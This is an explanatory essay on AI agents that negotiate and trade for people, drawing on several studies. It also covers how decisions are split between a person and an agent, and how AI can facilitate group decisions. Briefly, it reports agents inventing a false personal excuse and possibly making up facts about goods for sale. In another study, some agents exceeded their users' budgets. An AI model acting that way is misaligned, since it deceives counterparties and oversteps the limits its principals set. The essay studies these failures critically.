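*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economic analysis of markets with AI agents, distinguishes two causes of such gaps: people can't state all their preferences, and an agent can misunderstand the ones they do state. Better models mainly help with misunderstanding. In an example from related work, a worker on a website for paid research tasks wrote that he liked puzzles and never recorded audio. A language model could rank the available tasks from that description, and could reasonably infer that he would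 dislike recording video too. But a model can't infer that someone already owns a snowboard if nothing they say suggests it.

Shahidi and colleagues expect the problem to be larger for buyers than for sellers. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so the agent has to learn one trade-off. A buyer may care about light, noise, parks and the age of the building, and may not have noticed some of these preferences.

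Books are also a matter of taste, and here Project Swap provides a measurement. For any two of the ten books, the agent's ranking agreed with the person's 61% of the time. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But ten books form 45 pairs, and an agent that ranked them at random would be right about half of them. Subtracting the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order gives

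0.61 - 0.39 = 0.22,

where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation between them. Faced with two of the books at random, such an agent would choose the one its reader liked less about two times in five.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well with the information they had, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their readers. If so, a longer interview might help Ana more than a better negotiator would, at least for purchases that depend on taste.

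### How far instructions change the deal

Some people in Project Deal asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others wanted them to open with very low offers and bargain hard. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who wanted aggressive tactics. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the advantage shrank to roughly $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than other buyers, a difference that could easily be chance.

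The agents did respond to people's instructions. One participant asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent kept it up through entire negotiations. In one, for a folding bicycle, it wiped away a tear before asking for a discount.

Instructions mattered much more in the MIT negotiation tournament, where all agents shared one model and entrants had worked on their instructions to win. A remark in a ten-minute interview, as in Project Deal, is a much weaker intervention. Project Deal's participants also chose their own style, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a style from that of being the kind of person who chooses it.

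People's own traits may therefore matter even when the agent does all the negotiating. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's demographic characteristics and the way they write instructions affect how well their agents perform, a result that Anthropic acknowledges is in tension with its own. The higher asking prices suggest one possible reason, which is that ambitious sellers give their agents a higher price to start from. If so, a shy person who uses an agent to avoid haggling may still get a worse deal.

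Project Swap tested instructions more directly. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report, half of the 201 participants' agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Haiku to Opus improved the result six times as much.

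The cooperative agents scored slightly lower because they accepted a book that ranked lower for their own reader twice as often, a rate reported by Loupia (2026) in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*. The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями* reports that some did so knowingly, so that everyone would get a book.

Such a concession can be wasteful or very useful, depending on what follows. Suppose Ana has a history book and wants a novel, Ben has the novel and wants a cookbook, and Carla has the cookbook and wants the history book. No two of them can swap and both get what they want. But if Ben's agent trades the novel for Ana's history book, it can then trade that with Carla for the cookbook, and all three get their first choice. Ben's agent first has to accept a book he doesn't want, and he is stuck with it if Carla has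 already traded with somebody else.

Loupia also reports that the score relied on Claude's own ranking of the books. An agent could therefore score well by obtaining a book that Claude wrongly believed its reader would enjoy. Opus's advantage shows that it was better at getting what it aimed for, but with only 61% agreement between the rankings, the benefit to readers was probably smaller.

### The agent-quality gap

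Two people with the same goods, the same budget and the same wishes can get different results because one has a stronger agent. The two mixed markets in Project Deal measured this agent-quality gap. Because chance decided who got which model, differences between the people themselves can't easily explain the results:

| Effect of having Opus 4.5 instead of Haiku 4.5 | Estimate | p |
|---|---|---|
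| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item on offer would sell | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | -$2.45 | 0.015 |

In the market that counted, where every agent ran on Opus, one seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bicycle. The buyer's agent, which had a cowboy persona, offered $55, citing the tyres and the latch, and they settled at $65. When a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer, the price was $38.

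The price estimates compare the same item across markets, so they aren't skewed by whether Opus agents had better things to sell. But they depend on which deals took place, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have been better at spotting good opportunities. If so, the estimates would overstate its skill at haggling.

Both price effects were 12–13% of the mean price of $20.05. The $2.68 difference was more than a fifth of the median price of $12, but the mean is a fairer comparison because expensive items can pull up an average measured in dollars. One of them was a lab-grown ruby that Opus sold for $65 and Haiku for $35. Participants averaged just under three sales and three purchases per market, so losing on price every time would have cost a person about $14.50.

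On average, Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. For the same item, a Haiku buyer paid only $2.45 more, so much of the $5.55 gap probably reflects the two groups buying different goods.

The difference in the number of deals may have mattered more than the difference in prices. The average participant made between five and six deals per market, and people represented by Haiku made about two fewer. The market as a whole didn't necessarily lose those deals, since the four markets produced 782 in total, or about 196 each, while the all-Opus market that counted produced 186. Opus's advantage may have come partly from reaching buyers and sellers before Haiku agents did. In that case, if everyone upgraded to Opus, each person would pay for the better agent but no longer have an advantage over others.

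The gap arose even though everyone had started with the same $100 budget. This matters for proposals such as those in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which warns that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality and considers auctions as a way to divide resources fairly. An auction with simple rules might leave less room for haggling skill than an open market does, but it would still favour the person whose agent better estimated what to bid.

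How long the gap lasts will depend partly on the price of good agents. The best human negotiators are scarce, but software costs almost nothing to copy, so Shahidi and colleagues expect prices to stay low. They add that this would change if agents performed better with more computing power, because people could then spend large amounts on important deals. Realtid reports that Michelle Vaccaro, first author of the tournament study, thinks strong models could help people who have never been able to afford a representative, but could also widen the gap if mostly wealthy people get them.

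### Why people did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Both averages are close to the scale's midpoint of 4, which could mean that most deals were rated as fair or that deals unfair in opposite directions balanced out.

Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them ranked the goods and prices Opus obtained for them higher. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Satisfaction with individual deals was about 0.2 points out of 7 higher with Opus, but that difference could also be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out that some participants noticed a difference between the models.

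Even so, a weak agent might escape notice because its user can't see what another agent would have negotiated. Ana, for example, knows only what she paid for her bicycle. The survey in Project Deal showed people what had happened in all four markets, but an ordinary customer has to judge the agent by a single deal.

The participants were also unusual because they had volunteered, worked for the company whose models they were testing, and were trading with colleagues using money it had given them. They had lost nothing because of Haiku, since the mixed markets existed only for the study. Someone who had overpaid for a car by several thousand dollars would have more reason to investigate. The finding that 46% would pay for a similar service deserves the same caution.

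### The other side of the deal

A seller's agent may know its client's goods well and still describe them wrongly, because it can make up details. In Project Deal, one agent offered colleagues a free day with its owner's dog. Another agent replied late and invented an excuse, saying it had been busy moving into a new place and now had a "conversation-starting chair situation". Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person on the internet. The two people and the dog still had their day out, but an agent might also invent facts about what it is selling, such as that a car has new brakes.

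Delivery was very easy because buyers and sellers worked in the same office and met in person. A buyer could look at the item, and a seller who had misled a colleague would have to see them again at work. Strangers trading by post need inspection, returns and some way to settle disputes, all of which cost money.

Larger simulated markets reveal problems that might not arise among 69 colleagues. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which customers' agents search for businesses and deal with the businesses' agents. Under ideal search conditions, the strongest models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but performance fell sharply as the market grew. All models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

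With that preference, Ana's agent would choose the shop whose agent replies fastest. Making her agent wait for several offers before comparing them might help, although it could still prefer the first one listed.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied bargaining between agents for consumers and merchants. As in Project Deal, some models got much better results for their users than others. Some agents also exceeded their users' budgets or accepted unreasonable deals. A $100 limit in the payment system can stop Ana's agent from exceeding her budget, but not from paying $95 for a bicycle worth $40. This is one reason to let her approve the agreement before it becomes binding. How often an agent should ask for approval depends on how the person and the agent divide the decision.

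### Whether agents make trading cheaper

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that using a market has costs, which help explain why firms exist. People have to discover prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps them. Shahidi and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents, which could do all of these jobs very cheaply. People would then use agents to get better results, or to save a lot of effort even if the results were similar or worse. They might also make trades that they wouldn't have bothered with before.

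The argument can be written as a comparison. Let v be what Ana would gain from a trade before counting her time, k the cost of the time she would spend arranging it herself, c the cost of using an agent, and L what she loses because the agent makes a worse deal than she would. Trading in person is worth v - k, and delegating is worth v - L - c. She does better with the agent when

L + c < k.

Suppose someone could gain $5 by selling an old lamp, but advertising it and haggling would take time worth $8 to her. Without an agent, she wouldn't sell it. If an agent charges $1 and sells the lamp for $2.68 less than she could have, she still gains $1.32, so even a disadvantage as large as Haiku's can leave her better off than having no agent.

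If the agent also buys her a $12 item that she has no use for and can't resell, she needs about nine successful lamp sales to make up the loss. Bad purchases can waste more money than the saved haggling time is worth, so the information missing from Project Swap matters a great deal to the economic argument.

Project Deal shows that agents can complete ordinary trades without a fixed protocol, which is a necessary part of the case. It doesn't show how much value those trades created. The $4,000 is the total of the sale prices, but the value created depends on how much more each item was worth to its buyer than to its seller. Anthropic also didn't compare the agents with employees who traded for themselves, so the size of L and the time the agents saved are unknown.

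Cheaper haggling also changes who gets the surplus. The earlier calculation with alternating offers assumed that delay costs both sides the same. Now let each round of delay leave Ana with a fraction δ_A of a deal's value and Ben with δ_B. By the same reasoning, the shares s_A and s_B that each keeps when making the offer satisfy

s_A = 1 - δ_B s_B and s_B = 1 - δ_A s_A,

which gives

s_A = (1 - δ_B) / (1 - δ_A δ_B).

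When both fractions are 0.9, Ana keeps about 53%, as before. If an agent makes haggling almost effortless for her and raises her fraction to 0.99, while Ben still bargains for himself at 0.9, she keeps about 92%. If both have agents and both fractions are 0.99, her share falls back to about 50%. An agent's patience therefore helps most against people who have no agent. It helps much less when delay itself is the problem. If Ana needs the bicycle on Monday, an agent willing to negotiate for three weeks is of little use.

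Agents can also flood a market by making it easier to take part. A personalised job application used to take an evening, so sending one showed some interest in the job. Many firms now report several times as many applications as in earlier years. Shahidi and colleagues point out that using an agent can make sense for each applicant even if it makes hiring harder for everybody. They expect platforms to respond by charging for posts or limiting their number, which would deliberately restore some of the barrier that agents had removed.

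Shahidi and colleagues hope shoppers' agents will compare products carefully and ignore empty advertising, which would reward businesses for quality and value. The agents in *Magentic Marketplace* instead rewarded businesses for responding quickly. Newer models may have less of this bias, but the economic benefit depends on agents choosing better products, and easier search doesn't guarantee that. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which it largely failed to do. Sellers made their offers harder for people to compare, and they could make them harder for agents to compare too.

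### Agents in procurement

Companies already use negotiating software to buy supplies. Walmart tested a system from Pactum AI that discussed terms with suppliers through a chat interface. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first pilot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers involved and saved Walmart an average of 1.5%. One author was a Walmart executive, so these figures are best read as the company's own claims. They also predate today's language-model agents.

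When a supplier accepts a lower price, it loses what Walmart gains, so a saving for Walmart isn't necessarily a saving overall. Overall savings could come from both sides spending less time on negotiation, or from trades such as faster payment in return for a discount. Small supply contracts are a good place to look for these savings because a large company may have thousands that its buyers never have time to renegotiate. The company can also state its preferences on price and payment dates far more easily than Ana can explain which novel she would like to read next.

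## Dividing decisions between a person and an agent

A company with thousands of small supply contracts may let software settle them without asking anyone. Ana might let her agent book a meeting room in the same way, but she would want to read the terms before it signed a year's lease on an outside laboratory. For almost fifty years, engineers have been classifying the many ways to share a decision between these extremes.

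### From ten levels to three arrangements

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people steer underwater vehicles from a distance. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*:

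| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
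| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The original scale was never meant to tell designers which level to choose, though critics complained that it didn't. Parasuraman and colleagues went further by splitting a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For example, Ana's agent might read everyone's calendar without asking, but only suggest a time for the meeting. To choose the levels, Parasuraman and colleagues recommend looking first at how automation affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, then at its reliability and the consequences of mistakes.

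Most arrangements between a person and an agent built on a language model are one of three types. An advisor proposes an action, which the person can accept, change or reject. A delegate decides and acts on its own. A coach waits for the person's proposal and comments on it before the person acts. Coaching has no obvious place on the scale, because there the computer always starts by offering its own options.

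### A trading game with three kinds of help

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), at Harvard and Google DeepMind, compared the three arrangements in *Choose Your Agent*. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each of four colours. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but the other colours' values varied by player, and each player knew only their own values.

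The game lasted nine turns, so each player made three offers. Each offer was to trade a number of chips of one colour for a number of chips of another. The other two players privately accepted or declined, and if both accepted, one of them was chosen at random to make the trade. Players earned a bonus based on how much they had increased the total value of their chips during the game.

Suppose a red chip is worth $0.80 to Ana and $0.30 to Ben, while a blue chip is worth $0.20 to Ana and $0.60 to Ben. If Ana swaps four blue chips for four red ones, she gains 4 × 0.60 = $2.40 and Ben gains 4 × 0.30 = $1.20. If they swap eight for eight, both gain twice as much. A cautious trade can therefore be fair even when a larger one would benefit both people more.

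Each person played three games, one with each kind of help, in random order. All three assistants ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and had the same strategic instructions. Everyone in a group had the same kind of help available, but each player could ignore it on any turn. The others couldn't see who was using it. In the table, a score of 1 means the group achieved the largest possible gain. The last column shows what participants said they would choose if they played again.

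| Help available | Group score | Change from no AI | p | p, corrected for three comparisons | Would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.537 | | | | 21% |
| Advisor | 0.543 | +0.006 | 0.888 | 1.00 | 44% |
| Coach | 0.563 | +0.026 | 0.506 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Delegate | 0.621 | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 | 19% |

Only access to the delegate raised the group's score significantly, and this effect was not significant after the correction. Yet more than twice as many people preferred the advisor as preferred the delegate. The score without AI came from 72 groups in an earlier study with the same rules, pay and recruitment, so participants were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI.

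The evidence for individual gains is even weaker. Access to the delegate raised a player's own score by 0.028 (p = 0.067, or 0.20 after correction). About 35% of players never let the delegate make an offer, so Zhu and colleagues divided this gain by the share who did and got 0.043 (p = 0.061, or 0.18 after correction). They call these results suggestive and note that all of them go in the same direction. But the individual gain is the group's gain divided by three, so it isn't independent support. The adjusted figure is also right only if the whole gain went to players who delegated, and some may have gone to players who didn't.

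### How people filtered the AI's proposals

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter" in the other two arrangements. With the advisor, players asked for a proposal on 55% of their turns to make an offer, and 71% of those who asked sent the proposal unchanged. When they changed it, they made the trade smaller 49% of the time and larger 37%. Only 31% of players changed their offer after reading the coach's comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept to their first decision 96% of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite.

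A closer look at the completed trades supports only part of this explanation:

| Help available | Trades proposed with AI | Average joint gain | Trades proposed by hand | Average joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 158 | 3.20 | 157 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 157 | 2.90 | 200 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 160 | 3.29 | 186 | 3.11 |

The advisor's proposals led to about as many trades as the delegate's, and the trades were nearly as good. The total gain (the number of trades times their average gain) was 926 in the advisor games and 1,105 in the delegate games. Almost 90% of that difference comes from trades that people proposed by hand.

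Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bolder offers improved trading for everyone. Players who had access to the delegate but never used it for an offer gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier all-human groups. They also did slightly better than those who delegated, so a player might benefit from other players' delegates without using their own.

However, the 21.6% gain narrowly missed statistical significance even before correction (p = 0.054, rising to 0.16 after correction). These players had also chosen to bargain for themselves, and skilled bargainers may have been more likely to do so. People who ignored the advisor did no better than the all-human groups, though they should have benefited too if good AI proposals improved everybody's results. In simulation, all-agent groups scored 0.595, less than the 0.621 of groups that used the delegate for about half of their offers.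 Part of the delegate's advantage may therefore be due to chance.

### Why the game may overstate the case for delegation

The researchers told each agent what every chip was worth to its user. Economists call these induced values because people want the chips only for the money the experimenter attaches to them. A player who overrode the AI might use better or worse tactics, but had no private preferences to add. In Project Deal, by contrast, the control that people paid for in the chip game would have saved money for the buyer of the duplicate snowboard, who could have prevented the mistake just by looking at the proposed purchase.

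The time limit also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and Gemini took more than 10 seconds to respond. People using the advisor then had to read its proposal and decide, while the delegate acted on its own. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the time pressure may have led people to make quick offers of their own.

They also suggest that small, even swaps could build trust in a longer relationship, but a single trading session couldn't test this. Players didn't know which offers came from an AI. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment, people cooperated less once they knew their partner was a program, so a delegate might do worse when its counterparts know it is an AI.

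### Delegation as a commitment

Delegation might also help because it stops people from changing their minds. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. In the collective risk dilemma, a group must raise a certain sum together or its members risk losing whatever they kept. Neighbours who share a battery face a similar dilemma if each can save effort by leaving the others to keep it charged.

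Six players each received 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group raised 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they all lost it. Some participants played for themselves. Others picked one of five simple programs to play for them or set a program's rules, for example to contribute 4 whenever the other players had given less than 10 in the previous round. They then watched the program play and could not intervene.

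Groups of people reached the target in 8 of 12 cases, groups of ready-made programs in 13 of 15, and groups of customised programs in 7 of 8. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that a program keeps its owner from giving in to temptation or reacting to feeling betrayed. But the samples are very small, and the difference between people and ready-made programs is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.36). Groups of three people and three programs succeeded in 11 of 16 cases, hardly more often than people alone. Most participants who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time.

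*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness of such commitments in a larger experiment with 460 people. They played in groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50% risk of loss. People who delegated contributed in more rounds than those who played for themselves. But when players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, about half of the delegating groups reached the target, compared with 91% of the other groups. With only three possible contributions, the success rates did not differ significantly.

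The delegating groups were no less generous, averaging close to 80 units, but their contributions varied widely, so about half of the groups fell short. People playing for themselves could add more when they saw that the total was too low, whereas the owner of a program couldn't change it until the game was over. When the researchers unexpectedly announced a second game, people whose delegates had failed greatly increased their contributions. A delegate may therefore work better if its owner can adjust it along the way, although frequent changes would weaken the commitment.

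### Reasons to keep control

One reason to let Ana check an action before her agent takes it is that some mistakes can't be undone, as with the ticket she couldn't return. If her agent tells a supplier her maximum budget, she can't take that information back.

Ana also needs enough skill to recognise a mistake. If she stops negotiating, she may gradually lose the ability to judge her agent's contracts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some indication of how much that ability matters. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's knowledge of the task and judged how the session had gone.

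Novices' sessions produced firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices. Knowing the subject evidently helps people delegate, although the study didn't test whether delegating erodes that knowledge.

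Responsibility is another reason to keep control of a decision. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs in which automation had left operators with a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. A manager whose agent negotiates an important contract may be in the same position, answering for errors she had no chance to see. Zhu and colleagues accept that this can make keeping control rational. Delegation can also make dishonesty easier, because the person doesn't have to carry out the dishonest act.

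### Too little trust and too much

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In 2018 they found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. Zhu and colleagues think this best explains why the advisor was popular, since it let people override a stronger player.

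But the researchers had deliberately not told participants how well the AI played. Keeping the final say over an assistant of unknown ability is sensible, and it is hard to call this aversion without knowing what people would have done if they had known how well it played. Overconfidence doesn't seem to explain the refusals, because the participants who wanted no AI at all had been the least confident in their own ability before the game.

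The opposite mistake is over-reliance, or accepting an agent's work when it is wrong. Requests for approval can encourage this, because someone who has approved fifty harmless actions may not read the next one. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, calls this confirmation fatigue. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that people approve 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission.

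That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Suppose 7 of every 100 requests are harmful. A careful user who refuses exactly those 7 approves 93% of requests, and so does a careless user who refuses 7 at random, but the careless user lets through about 93% of the harmful ones. To measure over-reliance, researchers would need to know which requests people should have refused.

Willison prefers Claude Code's "auto mode", which blocks some actions itself so that people don't have to approve each one. But he notes that in one evaluation it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He also worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage.

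### Arrangements in between

Designers can combine the delegate's speed with some of the advisor's control by using a veto window, which is level 6 on the scale. For example, Ana's agent drafts an email to a supplier, shows it to her with its reasons, and sends it after 20 minutes unless she stops it. Zhu and colleagues recommend this design but haven't tested it.

With a veto window, silence counts as consent, even if Ana is silent because she is in a meeting. If 5% of the drafts contain a mistake and she reads only 60% of them in time, 2% of the emails will go out with a mistake, assuming she spots every one she reads. She could read every draft, but then the agent would save her less work.

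Another option is to require approval above a threshold. Suppose checking a purchase costs Ana $1 of her time and 5% of the agent's purchases are worthless to her. As in the earlier ask-or-act calculation, checking is worthwhile for any purchase above $20, because the expected loss is then more than $1. The rule also has to limit total spending, or the agent could make ten $19 purchases without asking. A price limit won't stop the agent from forwarding a confidential file, so irreversible actions need a separate rule.

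An agent can also escalate a decision, which means stopping to ask when it is uncertain. This saves Ana's attention for difficult cases, but it works only if the agent recognises them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that Claude Code has some awareness of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The agent that bought the second snowboard had no reason to be uncertain, so escalation would not have helped.

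With a shared plan, the agent writes down what it intends to do, the person edits the plan, and the agent carries it out. Before the agent starts, Ana could add that she already has a snowboard, or move a step that depends on a colleague's holiday. She doesn't have to approve every later action, but she may need to see the plan again if the agent departs from it.

People already divide programming work in a similar way. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. They made only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and to about 16 when Claude also made most of the planning decisions.

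### How much freedom people give agents in practice

Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, but users can switch this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

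Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The higher interruption rate supports this, since users who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. But the data covers only people who joined since September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was an unusually heavy user and may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

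People most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. When Claude stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), while 11% were to get approval.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it.

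Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, probably in part because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, though some of these may have been simulations, since Anthropic can't always tell whether an action has real consequences.

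## Decisions made by groups of people and agents

Ana can stop her own agent from buying the wrong thing, but the whole team chooses the supplier for the product trial. To decide well, a group has to bring out what only one member knows and weigh it fairly against what everybody knows. It then has to settle any remaining disagreement and commit to a choice. An agent can facilitate the discussion or take part as a member with its own information.

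### The hidden-profile problem

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are choosing between two suppliers, North and South. Five facts matter, and all count equally:

| Fact | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| North is cheaper | Everyone |
| North is closer | Everyone |
| South delivers a week sooner | Only Ana |
| South's equipment works with the team's software | Only Ben |
| South repairs faults for free | Only Carla |

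Each member of the group sees two reasons to choose North and one to choose South, so they would all choose North if they voted immediately. But together they know three reasons to choose South, which is the better choice. Psychologists call this a hidden profile and have used such tasks to study groups since the 1980s.

Talking doesn't automatically solve the problem, because a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. If each person mentions each fact they know with probability 0.5, each of North's advantages comes up with probability 1 - 0.5³ = 0.875. Only one person knows each of South's advantages, so all three come up with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. South needs all three to beat North, since two would only bring it level.

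The group may also weigh the facts badly after members share them. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which people discounted information that went against their first preference and found it more persuasive when others confirmed it, which nobody can do for facts that only Carla knows.

### Facilitators that don't know the answer

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event. They scored each city by adding 1 for each positive fact and subtracting 1 for each negative one. With all the facts, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2. But on the facts each member had, the runner-up scored 3 and the best city 1 or 2.

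Groups discussed the choice by text for ten minutes. Some had GPT-4o as a facilitator. It had none of the facts and wrote to the group every 90 seconds. Other groups had an ordinary participant as facilitator, a single reminder to share information, or no help.

Groups with GPT-4o brought up 2.9 more of the 30 facts on average than groups with no help. The human facilitator and the reminder made no significant difference. GPT-4o may have done better because it addressed particular members more often, in 68% of its messages compared with 25% for human facilitators. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of groups with no help.

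The extra facts did not lead to better decisions:

| Help | Groups that chose the best city | Groups whose facts, once counted, favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 60% |
| One reminder | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 63% |

The differences within each column are not statistically significant, but the gap between the columns is large. With GPT-4o, 63% of groups had shared enough facts to identify the best city, but only 23% chose it. Groups' choices were also more closely related to what they had heard about the runner-up, everyone's initial favourite, than to what they had heard about the best city. These groups evidently had more trouble weighing facts than sharing them.

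Córdova and colleagues got a better result with GPT-5, in 138 groups of three choosing among three job candidates. After each message, GPT-5 rated how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or play devil's advocate against an early favourite. It wrote the message with the highest rating if that rating was above 70 out of 100. In some groups everyone saw its messages, while in others it wrote to each member privately. It didn't know the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't simply persuade the group to choose the right one.

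All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of the unaided groups and in 56.5% of the groups with either kind of facilitation (p = 0.022 for each). Members also agreed much more often. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimous votes correspond to these counts, with 46 groups in each row:

| Facilitation | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
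| None | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private messages | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 | 12 | 8 |

When unaided groups agreed, they were right 65% of the time, not much less than the 70% and 68% for facilitated groups. Facilitation therefore seems to have helped mainly by getting groups to settle on a candidate and commit to it. Most of the additional groups that agreed chose the right candidate, which mattered because participants earned a bonus only for a unanimous correct vote. But facilitated groups also made a few more unanimous mistakes, and a majority vote might have given some of the split groups the right answer without any AI.

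Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the two experiments differ. Based on the shares in the city experiment, a rough 95% interval for GPT-4o's effect runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 6, far below the 24-point gain in the hiring experiment. The hiring task was easier in one respect, because each member started with a different favourite, so the group had to compare candidates. The researchers had also told participants to choose the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings, so the choice required little judgement. The hiring experiment also used a stronger model, GPT-5, which could challenge an early consensus, whereas GPT-4o's main instructions were to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and cons. Testing the GPT-5 facilitator on the city task would help separate these explanations.

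Participants rated the shared facilitator above the private one on all eight survey questions, although the two led to equally good decisions. Some disliked the private facilitator because it told each member something different. Ana's team might have the same complaint if everyone brought their own agent to a meeting.

### The Habermas Machine

Some decisions have no correct answer. Whether a team should work evenings before a launch depends on what its members want and consider fair. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large test of AI mediation for such questions, a series of experiments by Google DeepMind with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five used a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to discuss questions such as whether to lower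 the voting age to 16.

A discussion goes as follows:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank these drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, to select the drafts that members will see.
5. Members rank these drafts themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
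6. The system uses their criticisms to write new drafts, and the members vote again.

The way the system combines rankings affects which statement wins. Suppose five members rank three draft statements. Two rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. If only first choices count, A and C tie with two votes each and B comes last. But three of the five members prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs, therefore selects B, so a compromise can win even if few members rank it first.

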